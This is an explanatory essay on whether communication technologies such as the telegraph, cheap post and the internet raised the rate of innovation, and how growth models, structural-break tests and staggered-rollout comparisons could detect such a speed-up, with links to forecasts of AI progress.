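# Did the telegraph, radio and the internet speed up innovation, and how would we detect a speed-up in AI progress?

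## The question and what counts as an acceleration

Communication technologies such as the telegraph, radio and the internet cut the time and cost of moving information between people. Economic historians, and more recently people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), have asked whether these technologies also raised the innovation rate, meaning how fast new useful ideas appear. Before the Atlantic telegraph cable of 1866, a message between London and New York went by steamship and took more than a week. The cable carried it in minutes. Invention plainly did not speed up by the same factor. It may have sped up by a tenth, by half, or not at all, and a change of that size is hard to detect because the number of inventions was already rising every decade.

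A communication speed-up is a large, fairly sudden fall in the time or cost of moving information between people. The cable fits that definition well because it opened on a known date, but much else was changing at the time. A timeline by the Council on Foreign Relations places the spread of railways and telegraph lines, the telephone and faster printing all between 1814 and 1895. More patents in 1880 than in 1860 would therefore prove little about the cable. They might come from the railways or from trend growth, meaning continued progress at the rate already established (including steady exponential growth). It is more useful to compare what happened after a speed-up with what the earlier trend would have produced without it.

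### Why invention might follow the message

People expect faster communication to speed up innovation mostly because ideas build on other ideas. Suppose a technology needs ten discoveries in a row, and each takes one year of waiting for news of the previous result and then five years of work. The chain takes sixty years. Instant news would cut that to fifty, so discoveries would arrive 20% faster. This gain is small compared with the improvement in communication speed, because waiting took up only a sixth of the time.

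Faster channels could also reduce duplicated effort. Two inventors who have never heard of each other may spend years on the same problem, when a letter or telegram would let one of them work on something else. Faster channels also help people who each have half of a solution find each other. In *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen adds that people who work together have to put their thoughts into symbols, which software can access more readily than thoughts in someone's head, so more communication gives software more to improve.

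But more contact does not necessarily lead to more invention. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, points out that groups spread promising solutions quickly but also herd, so one dominant view crowds out the others. Faster news does not always reduce duplicated work either, because more people also learn which problem is ready to be solved. In the early 1950s, groups in Cambridge, London and Pasadena were all trying to work out the structure of DNA at the same time.

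Slow messages may also never have been the main limit on innovation. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. If he is right, inventors could already communicate fast enough before the cable, unless it let them pool their brain power to an extent that letters had not.

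### Three shapes of response

Suppose the stock of useful ideas stands at 100 and has been growing by 2% a year when a new communication channel opens. The table shows the stock over six years under trend growth and three possible responses. "Faster growth" means about 4% a year, or two ordinary years of progress each year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend growth | 100 | 102.0 | 104.0 | 106.1 | 108.2 | 110.4 | 112.6 |
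| Jump in level | 100 | 108.2 | 110.4 | 112.6 | 114.9 | 117.2 | 119.5 |
| Temporary rise in growth (three years) | 100 | 104.0 | 108.2 | 112.6 | 114.9 | 117.2 | 119.5 |
| Lasting rise in growth | 100 | 104.0 | 108.2 | 112.6 | 117.2 | 121.9 | 126.8 |

With a jump in level, the stock reaches in year 1 the value it would have reached in year 4 on trend, and then grows at 2% again. Forecasters call such a jump a discontinuity and measure it in years of progress at the earlier rate, so this is a three-year discontinuity. The lasting result is called a level effect, because the stock stays permanently above trend (here by 6%) while its growth returns to the old rate, so growth in year 5 alone would look normal.

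An acceleration is a rise in the growth rate itself, and it can be temporary or lasting. A temporary acceleration ends at the same level as the jump, so the two rows are identical from year 3 onward. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. While workplaces were installing it, better light and fewer accidents raised productivity growth. Once every workplace had it, growth fell back, but output per hour stayed at its higher level.

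A lasting rise in growth looks the same as a temporary one until year 3. If the rise lasts, the stock is 13% above trend by year 6 and the gap is still widening. But an observer in year 3 sees only that growth has doubled, and cannot tell from the data alone which path the series is on. Anyone studying a technology from the last few years is in the same position.

Most records of invention can also mislead because they count each year's additions, not the stock. Under trend growth, the additions behind the table are about 2 units a year. With the jump, they reach 8.2 for a single year and then return to just above 2. With the temporary acceleration, they are a little over 4 for three years and then drop to 2.3. A spike in yearly patents that soon fades may therefore reflect a permanent gain in the stock.

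### What stands in for ideas

Nobody can count useful ideas directly, so every estimate of the innovation rate uses a proxy. For the nineteenth century the usual proxy is patents, because they record dates, names and places. But inventors file patents when it benefits them, and governments change the terms. Britain's Patents Act of 1883 cut the initial fee from £25 to £4, and applications more than doubled the next year. Someone who took the count at face value would mistake that jump for a surge in invention. Patent counts also weight a trivial gadget the same as the telephone, and they miss whatever inventors kept secret.

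Researchers weight each patent by the number of later patents that cite it, so that important patents count for more. But recent patents have had little time to collect citations, and United States patents have included printed lists of citations only since 1947. A worse problem for studies of communication is that a faster or cheaper channel makes earlier work easier to find, so citations can rise even if the ideas don't change.

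Another way to measure a patent's importance is to score its text. A patent counts as important if its wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. This works on old patents that have no citation lists, but a patent can score highly for using newly fashionable words rather than for a new idea, and the results depend on choices in the software. Baily and colleagues faced a similar choice when they counted AI-related patents in the United States. They included only patents that a classifier built on a language model rated at least 93% likely to concern AI, which was the most conservative setting available. With that setting, the count began to rise in 2018, soon reached a level 50% higher, and has stayed there since 2019. A looser setting would have included more patents and could have changed the size of the rise.

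Lists of major inventions exclude trivial ones, but they are compiled with hindsight. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a post by the researcher Katja Grace for an online reading group, Phil Goetz reported an unpublished count from four lists of significant advances. He wrote that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, so the overall rate of advances had hardly changed. His figure measures research productivity, the rate of progress per unit of research effort. He attributed its fall to the way science is organized, which lets it add people but not absorb most of what they find.

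Others in the thread thought that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, described each of his experiments as far more complicated than the one before. The way the lists are compiled may also explain the flat count. If compilers pick the one or two most striking things from each generation, however much it produced, the count will stay flat even if innovation accelerates.

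Counts of scientific papers cover discoveries that nobody would patent, but the counts also grow when universities reward publication and researchers split one result into several articles. A participant in Grace's thread noted that papers per scientist had risen dramatically but authors per paper had also risen, and did not know whether the two cancelled out.

The last stand-in, total factor productivity, measures the effect of ideas rather than their number. It is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. The economist Moses Abramovitz, whom Baily and colleagues quote, called it in 1956 "some sort of measure of our ignorance". It reflects new ideas, but also government policy, labour markets and competition between firms. It also moves with the business cycle, because in a recession factories stand half idle and measured productivity falls, even though firms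 have the same technical knowledge as before. And it responds late, since a new idea adds nothing to output until firms use it. An effect of the 1866 cable could take decades to reach the productivity figures, by which time the telephone and electric power would be affecting them too.

### Tools for researchers and tools for everyone

Economists have names for two routes by which a technology can affect innovation. One is as a general-purpose technology, which spreads widely through the economy, keeps improving and prompts further innovations in the firms that adopt it. Baily and colleagues use the electric dynamo as their example. It first replaced the belts that carried power from a steam engine to the machines. It then let firms lay out their factories differently, because wires can go anywhere. Each such change gives growth a temporary boost, as the light bulb did, but a long series of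 overlapping boosts can keep growth high for decades.

An invention of a method of invention makes research more productive. Baily and colleagues credit the term, at second hand, to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925. They note that the economist Zvi Griliches saw hybrid corn this way in 1957, because it gave breeders a procedure for producing new varieties, each suited to its own region. Their own leading example is the compound microscope. They expect such inventions to raise productivity growth for a sustained period, because they lower the cost of every later piece of research. But if ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, a better research tool may raise the level of productivity without a lasting increase in its growth rate. We need a growth model to work out the conditions under which faster growth would last.

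Communication technologies can be both research tools and general-purpose technologies. Baily and colleagues say that inventions can make research more efficient by improving communication, and their examples include the printing press and TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. They also list printing, the internet and the railway as general-purpose technologies. Neither list includes the telegraph or radio, which leaves both unclassified. The omission is not a finding that they fail to qualify, because the lists are only examples and the list of research tools rests on the economists' own judgment.

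A channel's effect on the innovation rate depends mostly on whether it reached people doing research and carried what they needed. Telegraph companies charged by the word, and a telegram could not hold a drawing or a long proof, so the telegraph could transform the cotton trade while scientists still exchanged papers by post. A rise in economic output after a telegraph line opened is therefore weak evidence that invention sped up. It would be stronger evidence if inventors produced more for the same effort once the line reached them.

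### How the question reached AI forecasting

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed the human one: it could be faster, be qualitatively better, or consist of many smaller minds. Bostrom called the third collective superintelligence. In Grace's summary, such a system is good at tasks that break into parts, and it improves when it gains more members or organizes them better. Bostrom illustrated it with an imaginary "MegaEarth", so populous that even if only one person in 10 billion were a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive at once and new ideas would come very quickly. Goetz offered his count of advances per scientist as a reply to this passage.

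Collective superintelligence ties communication to AI in two ways. First, the study notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote a passage in which Bostrom expects better organizational intelligence to accelerate science and technology, and so perhaps to bring AI sooner. Second, a system of many minds depends on the links between them. Grace observed that such a system needs tasks its members can divide, has more communication overhead, and cannot make any one member as fast as a single speeded-up mind. A better channel reduces only the communication overhead.

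The reading group reached this chapter in the week before 20 October 2014. Someone asked in the comments how much collective intelligences had improved because of faster channels, "from letters and telegrams to instant messaging". It was probably Grace, because she told readers in the group's opening post, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, that her discussion questions were in the comments, and she did the same in October. A participant could also have asked it. No reply follows the question in the thread.

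Whether the telegraph, radio and the internet sped up innovation would bear on another dispute in the same discussion. One participant argued that the case for an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, seems to apply equally to organizations, and that anyone who expects it only of AI should explain the difference. The history of communication offers a partial test, because each new channel let groups of people communicate much faster without changing their individual minds. The test is only partial because AI could change the minds too. Bostrom expected digital components to run about ten million times faster than neurons and to communicate about two million times faster, and the telegraph offers evidence only about the effects of faster communication.

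## What faster communication should do to growth, and the tests that would show it

Economists who study long-run growth often describe invention with an idea production function. It relates the number of new ideas each year to the number of people looking for them and the ideas they already have:

new ideas per year = δ · L^λ · A^φ

L is the number of researchers and A is the existing stock of ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they find only 1.4 times as many, because some of them are working on the same problems. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. In *Growth and Ideas*, the economist Charles Jones (2004) explains that φ is positive if earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive, and negative if they make new ideas harder to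 find.

The remaining term, δ (delta), covers everything else that affects researchers' productivity. The simplest way to model faster communication is as a rise in δ, because the same number of people with the same stock of ideas then produce more new ideas per year.

The growth rate of the stock is the number of new ideas divided by the stock itself. Writing β (beta) for 1 − φ gives:

growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^β

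β measures how quickly further percentage gains become harder to achieve. If β is 2 and the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort produces only a quarter of the earlier growth rate. Growth can therefore stay constant only if research effort, L^λ, rises as fast as A^β. This happens when the growth rate equals λ times the growth rate of researchers, divided by β. δ does not appear in that expression, so as long as β is above zero, a one-time improvement in communication leaves the long-run growth rate where it was.

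### What a one-time improvement does

Suppose that λ times the growth of researchers is 2% a year and β is 2, so ideas grow at 1% a year. A new channel then multiplies δ by m = 1.5. Growth rises to 1.5% at once, because nothing else in the formula has had time to change.

But the stock of ideas is now growing at 1.5% a year, so A² is growing at about 3%, while research effort is still growing at 2%. The growth rate of ideas therefore starts to fall, by about a hundredth in the first year (from 1.5% to 1.485%), and keeps falling more and more slowly until it is back at 1%.

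At that point the number of researchers and the growth rate are the same as they would have been without the channel, but δ is 1.5 times as high, so the formula requires A^β to be 1.5 times as high too. The stock is therefore permanently larger by a factor of m^(1/β), which here is the square root of 1.5, a gain of about 22%. Jones's expression for the stock of ideas under steady growth has the same exponent on his version of δ.

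The table follows this example for a century. The last column shows the gain if β were 0, with growth again starting at 1%.

| Years after the channel opens | Growth rate, β = 2 | Stock above trend, β = 2 | Stock above trend, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.38% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 1.29% | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 1.14% | 14.7% | 28% |
| 100 | 1.05% | 20% | 65% |

If β is 0, growth no longer depends on A. Growth rises to 1.5% and stays there, so the gap from the old trend widens without limit. That column assumes a constant number of researchers. If their number kept growing, the growth rate would grow exponentially too. Jones points this out about the early-1990s models that set φ to 1.

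The two cases look almost the same at first, as do the temporary and lasting accelerations described earlier. After ten years the gains are 4.4% and 5.1%, and no historical measure of ideas is precise enough to tell those apart.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on β. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives rough values of 3 for the United States economy and 0.2 for the density of computer chips. Multiplying δ by 1.5 would eventually raise the stock by 14% if β is 3, and more than sevenfold if β is 0.2. How long the boost lasts, measured relative to the old growth rate, depends on how fast research effort is growing and not on β. Half of the extra growth is gone after about 26 years if research effort grows at 2% a year, and after about 13 years if it grows at 4%.

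Communication might also raise λ, by helping researchers avoid working on the same problems. Unlike δ, λ affects long-run growth. Suppose the number of researchers grows at 2.5% a year and β is 2. Raising λ from 0.8 to 1 would increase long-run growth from 1% to 1.25% a year, for as long as the number of researchers kept growing at that rate. Jones's models treat λ as fixed, so we would need data to find out whether any channel has raised it.

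A channel could also bring in people who had been cut off from research. That would increase L, but a one-time increase in the share of people doing research has only a level effect, like a rise in δ. Jones makes a similar argument about education. Twenty years of education makes each researcher more productive than an unschooled one, but by a constant amount, so the gain doesn't compound.

Level effects can still raise growth for a very long time. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, attribute more than three quarters of American growth since 1950 to rising education and research intensity, and expect growth to slow eventually as those effects fade. So several decades of fast growth after a new communication channel opened would not prove that the long-run growth rate had changed.

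### Slow adoption and the limit from waiting time

The example assumed that every researcher started using the channel on the day it opened, but companies have to build lines, prices have to fall and people have to learn what the channel is good for. If δ rises evenly to 1.5 times its old value over thirty years, growth peaks at about 1.33%. If it takes fifty years, the peak is about 1.27%. The eventual gain is still 22%, but growth rises by only a quarter or a third of a point over several decades and then falls back just as gradually, so a graph of yearly growth would show no obvious date when anything changed.

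A 50% increase in δ is also a generous assumption. One way to check it is to estimate how much of their time researchers spend waiting for information. If the share is 10%, instant communication would let them finish ten days' work in nine, so work would go at most 1/(1 − 0.1), or 1.11, times as fast. With β at 2, growth would rise from 1% to 1.11%, and the stock of ideas would end up about 5% above trend. In the chain of ten discoveries described earlier, waiting took up a sixth of the time, so removing it gave a gain of 20%. A 50% gain would require researchers to have spent a third of their time waiting.

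The 10% is only an assumption, but whatever the share, faster messages save no more time once the waiting is gone. Computer designers call this reasoning Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, and use it to calculate how much a program speeds up when only one part of it runs faster. In research, even a 1.11-fold speed-up may be too high an estimate, because someone waiting for a letter can usually work on something else.

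However, the calculation covers only information that researchers knew they were waiting for, and omits ideas they would never have come across. Two strangers who each have half of a solution are not waiting for each other, so a record of their time would show no delay, but a cheap journal or an affordable letter could make the invention possible. The calculation also omits duplicated effort, which people would record as work. The 1.11 is therefore a limit on what faster delivery can do for people already in contact. A fall in price that brings new people into contact could have a larger effect, which is a reason to study cheap post as well as fast cables.

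### Jumps in years of past progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to inform forecasts about AI, has searched historical records for discontinuities, or sudden jumps in progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention then raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts reports jumps of at least ten years as "substantial" and those of at least a hundred as "large".

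The researchers have to decide what the old trend was. They usually treat it as linear or exponential, and they calculate its rate from the first and last points of their chosen period rather than from a line of best fit. If progress seems to have sped up, they generally start a new trend at the third point. They label a discontinuity "robust" only if one of them judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, because a point off the trend isn't surprising when the data are badly scattered.

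This method works well for the speed of messages, which can rise enormously in a day, but less well for the effects of communication on invention. In the example with m at 1.5, the first year contains one and a half years of progress, a discontinuity of half a year. AI Impacts would not report it, even though the lasting gain of 22% is worth about 20 years of progress at the old rate. If the only figures were fifty years apart, the same history would show a discontinuity of about 14 years and would pass the threshold. So the result depends partly on how often people recorded the data.

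Book production grew faster after Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press in the fifteenth century. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the number of books made in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years afterwards, a rise in growth from about 0.7% to 1.6% a year. The faster growth continued until the data end in 1800, so it was far more than a one-off jump. By one estimate that AI Impacts cites, the press cut the labour cost of making a book by a factor of 341, so even in this case growth rose by a much smaller factor than the cost fell.

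The figures are rough estimates by the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who had to apply many corrections to a sample of surviving manuscripts. Each data point is the number of books produced in the previous hundred years, so it can't show what happened in any particular decade. AI Impacts calculates discontinuities of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550, which look like effects of the printing press, but also discontinuities of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before the press existed. The change in doubling time is better evidence because it uses the whole period on each side.

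Whether printing caused a discontinuity in English book prices depends on where the old trend starts. Prices fell sharply after printing arrived, but they may also have fallen around 1350, when paper began to replace parchment. The press probably produced a discontinuity relative to prices after the switch to paper, but if the trend starts before that switch, the fall after printing could just be a continuation of the earlier decline. AI Impacts considers the data too poor to decide, since there are only 32 price quotations from before 1450.

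More books do not necessarily mean more inventions. Book production measures how much people used printing. Buringh and van Zanden attribute the later growth in book production to falling prices, rising literacy and a growing market of readers, and many of those readers were buying fiction. The printing figures therefore show that a communication technology can raise the growth rate of communication for centuries, but they don't show how it affected the innovation rate.

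### Testing for a break in the trend

A statistical test can help show whether growth really changed or a few good years came together by chance. A structural break is a date at which the trend of a series changes. If the researcher knows the date in advance, the standard method is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The researcher fits one model to the whole series and separate models to the years before and after the date, then compares the errors.

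Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would produce. Suppose we have 104 years of growth rates and predict each year's growth from a constant and the previous year's growth. That model has two coefficients. Its squared errors add up to 100 with a single model and to 90 with separate models for each side of the date. The test statistic, F, is the improvement per extra coefficient divided by the remaining error per spare observation:

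F = (10 / 2) / (90 / 100) = 5.6

The 100 in the second bracket is the 104 observations minus the four coefficients of the two separate models. If growth had not changed, F would exceed about 3.0 only 5% of the time, so a value of 5.6 would be good evidence of a break.

This holds only if the researcher chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who tries every year and keeps the best one has many chances to find a break by luck. The Quandt-Andrews test allows for that search by comparing the largest F across all the candidate dates with a higher threshold. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen 2012), a set of lectures, recommends the usual rule of excluding candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the series, because a break there would leave one of the two models with too few observations.

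*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives the higher thresholds. For a 5% test of two coefficients that searches the middle 70% of the series, the threshold is 11.72, compared with 5.97 for a single date. These are totals for both coefficients, so we divide by two to get thresholds for F of 5.86 and about 3.0. The F of 5.6 in the example would pass if the researcher had fixed the date beforehand, but fail if the researcher had searched for it. The thresholds also assume that the explanatory variables have no trend, which is why the example uses growth rates instead of a line drawn through the level of patents.

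A historian of the telegraph could test for a change at the date the first line opened, the date prices fell, or the date most inventors could reach an office. Anyone who tries all three is also searching for a date and needs the higher threshold. A significant result does not prove that the change was sudden. *Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, notes that the search test also tends to reject stability when the relationship changes slowly. That makes the test useful for technologies that spread gradually, but the date it picks out may not mean much.

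Tests on American economic growth show how fragile these results can be. The textbook chapter tests a model that predicts quarterly growth from 1962 to 2012 and finds a break at the end of 1980, with an F-statistic of 6.65, above the 1% threshold of 6.02. Hansen tests a different forecasting model on data from 1960 to 2011, and the best estimate of the break date is again the end of 1980. By the standard tables, a break that strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

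Hansen then checks the result with a simulation. He keeps the explanatory variables, replaces the actual growth figures with random noise of the same size, and repeats the whole search at least a thousand times. Breaks as strong as the one in the actual data appear in 10.6% of the simulations, so the break is no longer significant even at the 10% level. He concludes that the search test finds far too many breaks in small samples. A century of yearly patent counts has about half as many observations as his quarterly series.

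He has similar trouble dating the break. One method gives a 90% confidence interval of 1979 to 1982, and another gives 1981 to 2011. The fall in volatility was much easier to detect than a change in growth. He finds very strong evidence that growth became steadier around 1983, when its variance fell to about a third of its earlier level.

Growth may also have changed at more than one date. Within one lifetime, Britain and the United States got railways, telegraphs and telephones, fought wars and passed new patent laws. If a series has two breaks and the researcher tests for only one, the estimated date will be near one of the two, which might be the war rather than the telegraph. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed tests for several breaks at once and a fast way to search the possible combinations of dates. But each additional break leaves fewer years between breaks, which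 makes the growth rate in each period harder to estimate.

Recent changes are also difficult to detect because the search test has little power near the end of a series, and the usual rule leaves out the last 15% altogether. Andrews (2003), in *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests*, proposes a test for changes with very few observations after them, possibly only one. In Hansen's account, the researcher compares the errors in the latest period with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. If few of the earlier stretches were as unusual, something has probably changed, but the comparison cannot show whether the change will last.

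### Good years that come in runs

All these tests are less reliable when one year's growth depends on the last, which statisticians call autocorrelation. A boom may raise patenting for five years, which can look like a break. If successive years have a correlation of 0.5, ninety years of data give an estimate of average growth about as precise as thirty independent years would. Researchers can allow for this in their margins of error, but Hansen warns that the search test is "not well investigated" for such data.

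In an extreme case, every shock is permanent. Suppose a lucky year adds 5% to the stock of ideas and the stock never returns to its old path. Several lucky years could then put it well above the earlier trend for decades, even though its expected growth never changed. This looks much like the level effect of a new channel, so before tests could distinguish this kind of wandering from a trend with a break, someone could easily have credited a lucky decade to the telegraph. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists such tests as one of the three major advances of the previous fifteen years.

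### How much data a test needs

A test also has to be able to find an effect that is really there. Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a new channel raises average growth by 0.4 points. We want an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a 5% test, the years are independent, and we know the date. The number of years needed on each side is:

2 × (2.8 × 2 / 0.4)² ≈ 390

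The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for testing at the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. We would need about 390 years of data before the channel opened and another 390 afterwards, with no other change in growth. If the rise were only 0.11 points, as in the waiting-time example, we would need about 5,000 years on each side.

Most historical series cover closer to fifty years on each side. With that much data, growth has to rise by about 1.1 points for us to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the example with m at 1.5, extra growth averages only 0.27 points over the first fifty years, because it fades. The chance of detecting it is about one in ten, even though researchers have become 50% more productive and the stock of ideas is by then 15% above trend.

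A missing break is therefore weak evidence that a technology had no effect. In the fifty-year example, the test would find no break 89% of the time if the effect was real and 95% of the time if there was no effect. Jones notes that American income per person has grown at a fairly stable rate of around 2% a year for the past 150 years. So no communication technology can have permanently doubled American growth over that period, but there could have been several boosts of a few tenths of a percentage point. These may even have helped to keep growth at 2% while ideas became harder to find.

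A positive result from so little data would also be misleading. With fifty years on each side, the measured rise has to be almost 0.8 points to pass the test, nearly three times the true average in the example. Studies that found a break would mostly be those in which chance had inflated the measured rise.

More precise measures greatly reduce the number of years needed, because that number rises with the square of the variation. If growth varied by half a point a year instead of 2 points, 25 years on each side would be enough to detect a rise of 0.4 points. National productivity is unlikely ever to be that steady, but historians can instead look at many places that got the same technology at different times.

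### Comparing early and late places

A staggered rollout study compares places or groups that received a technology earlier with those that received it later or not at all. Suppose inventors in towns with an early telegraph line went from 100 patents a year to 150, while inventors in towns still without one went from 40 to 50. Patents rose by 50% in the connected towns and 25% in the others, so the estimated effect is 1.5 divided by 1.25, or a 20% increase. A national boom or a new patent law that raised patenting by the same proportion everywhere would cancel out, which removes much of the variation that makes national figures hard to use.

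The comparison relies on parallel trends, the assumption that patents in the two groups of towns would have grown at the same rate without the telegraph. That is often doubtful, because companies built lines first where they expected customers, and those towns may already have been growing faster. Researchers can check whether patents in the two groups grew at the same rate before the line arrived. This check is useful, but a short or noisy record could hide a difference, and a town's prospects might have improved just before the company chose it. The evidence is better if towns got a line for a reason unrelated to their own prospects, such as lying between two large cities.

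Parallel trends also mean different things for percentages and for counts. If patents in the later towns had risen from 40 to 60, both groups would have grown by 50%, and the estimated effect in percentage terms would be zero. But the early towns would still have gained 30 more patents than the later towns. Researchers have to decide which comparison makes sense before they see the results.

Once many towns have a telegraph line, a simple calculation may use towns connected in 1850 as the comparison for towns connected in 1860. If patents in the 1850 towns are still rising because of the telegraph, part of the effect is counted as the normal trend, and the estimate for the 1860 towns is too low. Comparing each group only with towns that don't yet have a line avoids this. But no such towns remain once the last one is connected, so these studies usually measure effects over years or a few decades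 and can rarely show whether growth eventually returned to its old rate.

These studies measure relative gains, which is their most important limit for judging whether innovation as a whole sped up. Suppose two towns have 100 equally productive inventors each, and ten move from the town without a telegraph to the town with one. The telegraph town now has 110 inventors and the other has 90, so the comparison shows a gain of 22%, even though the total number of inventions is the same. This can also happen without any inventor moving, if customers and investors switch to inventors they can reach by wire.

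Shared ideas can bias the result in the opposite direction. Jones warns against applying his growth model to single countries, because nearly all countries eventually benefit from ideas invented elsewhere. Similarly, if someone in a connected town invents a better loom and inventors in an unconnected town nearby improve on it, patents rise in both towns and the comparison understates the telegraph's effect.

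Researchers can look for displaced work by following inventors when they move, or by checking whether patents fell in nearby towns as they rose in connected ones. They can also compare whole regions, so that a move from one town to its neighbour does not count as a gain. But using larger areas leaves fewer to compare, which makes the estimates less precise, and even national totals could count a move as a gain if inventors moved between countries.

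## Cheap post and railways, 1840 to 1914

The letter post and the railway are good first cases because economists have matched both to records of who invented or published what, and where. Britain's Uniform Penny Post is the clearest case. On 10 January 1840, the Post Office replaced charges that rose with distance with a flat rate of one penny for any letter of up to half an ounce, sent anywhere in the United Kingdom. The reform made letters cheaper without speeding up the mail coaches and trains that carried them.

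*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the old charges, which depended on the distance along the post roads and the number of sheets. The table gives the charges in pence.

| Distance | One sheet, before | One sheet, after | Three sheets, before | Three sheets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 4 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 100 miles | 9 | 1 | 27 | 2 |
| 200 miles | 11 | 1 | 33 | 2 |
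| 400 miles | 13 | 1 | 39 | 2 |

A one-sheet letter became threepence cheaper for people ten miles apart and a shilling cheaper for people 400 miles apart. If postage was holding back the exchange of ideas, that exchange should have grown most between distant places after 1840.

The old rates were high even for professional scientists. A three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh had cost 10–20% of a professor's daily pay, and now it cost 1% at most. The number of letters in Great Britain rose from 73 million in 1839 to 151 million in 1840, and reached 302 million in 1849. John Henslow, the professor who had mentored Charles Darwin, used the new rate to organize farming experiments by post. He sent out 100 copies of his instructions, and told the reform's main advocate, Rowland Hill, that he "never could have sustained" the resulting correspondence at the old prices.

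### Citations between distant scientists

To find out whether scientists exchanged more ideas, Hanlon and colleagues studied citations in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society, then the leading British scientific journal. Its authors usually cited a person rather than a publication, by printing a surname in capitals. The researchers identified each person and where they lived. They collected 1,251 citations to living scientists in Great Britain from 389 articles published between 1830 and 1849 by authors who were also in Great Britain. They then matched each author and cited scientist to a post town and compared the 1830s with the 1840s.

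Their method allows for any change between decades in how many citations each town made or received, so the result would not be affected if Cambridge hired a productive chemist in 1842. They look only at whether citations shifted towards places that had been expensive to write to. They leave out citations between two Londoners, who could visit each other.

In the 1830s, doubling the postage between two towns went with about 56% fewer citations. In the 1840s, a doubling of the old postage went with only 22% fewer. The researchers say that about 70% of the earlier penalty disappeared (measured in logarithms), and they attribute the remainder to other effects of distance. A stricter comparison, which controls for all permanent features of each pair of towns, including distance, gives a slightly larger effect. However, it uses only 345 observations, because most pairs of towns never cited each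 other.

This is good evidence that cheap letters changed whose work scientists used, but much weaker evidence that they increased scientific output. An author who replaced a citation to a neighbour with one to somebody in Edinburgh would contribute to the effect without changing the total number of citations. Authors in Great Britain published 218 articles in the journal in the 1830s and 171 in the 1840s. Their citations to other scientists in Great Britain fell from 673 to 578, although citations per article rose from 3.1 to 3.4. A single journal is a poor guide to a whole country's output, so the decline doesn't show that cheap post harmed science, but these figures show no sign of a surge.

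### Patents in towns that gained more

Patents come closer to measuring invention, but each one belongs to a single town rather than a pair of towns. Hanlon and colleagues therefore calculated how much the reform improved each town's access to possible correspondents. Their measure adds up the other towns that residents could write to, giving more weight to those that were large, well connected, and cheap to reach. They estimated the weights from the letters that 579 towns sent to London in one week of January 1838. To separate the effect of postage from that of distance, they compared towns just either side of the distances at which the charge rose by a penny.

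They then compared patents in 349 towns in England and Wales before and after 1840, excluding London because it had far more patents than anywhere else. They controlled for population and for access to markets by road, water and rail. In their preferred version, they compared each town only with others in the same county.

Towns whose access improved more produced more patents. Hanlon and colleagues report an increase of 2.2% to 3.3% over the pre-reform average for each additional standard deviation of improvement. That figure looks too low, because they read their coefficients, 0.075 and 0.114, as numbers of extra patents per town. In their Poisson model, coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the expected count, so these two mean increases of about 8% and 12%. The coefficient for the years after 1840 in the simplest version of the model supports the logarithmic reading. It is 0.591,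 which as a logarithm means a rise of 81%, and average patents per town actually rose by 80%, from 3.4 to 6.2.

The corrected estimate of 12% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1% to 27%, so it is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. Without the controls, the estimate falls to 3%, which chance could easily produce. With two other ways of calculating access, it rises to 31% and 48%. Nearly all the versions give a positive estimate, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

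These gains are also relative, because the comparison shows only that towns with a larger cut in postage did better than towns with a smaller one. Patents in the average town rose by 80% between the two decades, but railway building, population growth and courts that had become friendlier to patent holders in the 1830s may also have contributed.

Even on the generous assumption that the reform made every inventor in the country 12% more productive, the growth model with β at 2 predicts that the stock of ideas would end up only about 6% above trend. That change is too small to find in national records. Comparing towns can detect an effect of this size, but the national total can't then be used to check whether some towns gained only at the expense of others.

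### A more reliable post in the United States

American postal reform in the 1880s and 1890s made the service more reliable without changing prices. Until then, politicians had given post office jobs to their supporters, and staff often lost their jobs when a new party took power. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required competitive exams for many federal jobs and protected the people in those jobs from being fired for political reasons. It first applied to post offices with at least fifty employees, which were in 23 large cities. Post offices in another 30 cities reached that size over the next decade, and in 1893 a presidential order extended the rules to more than 500 others.

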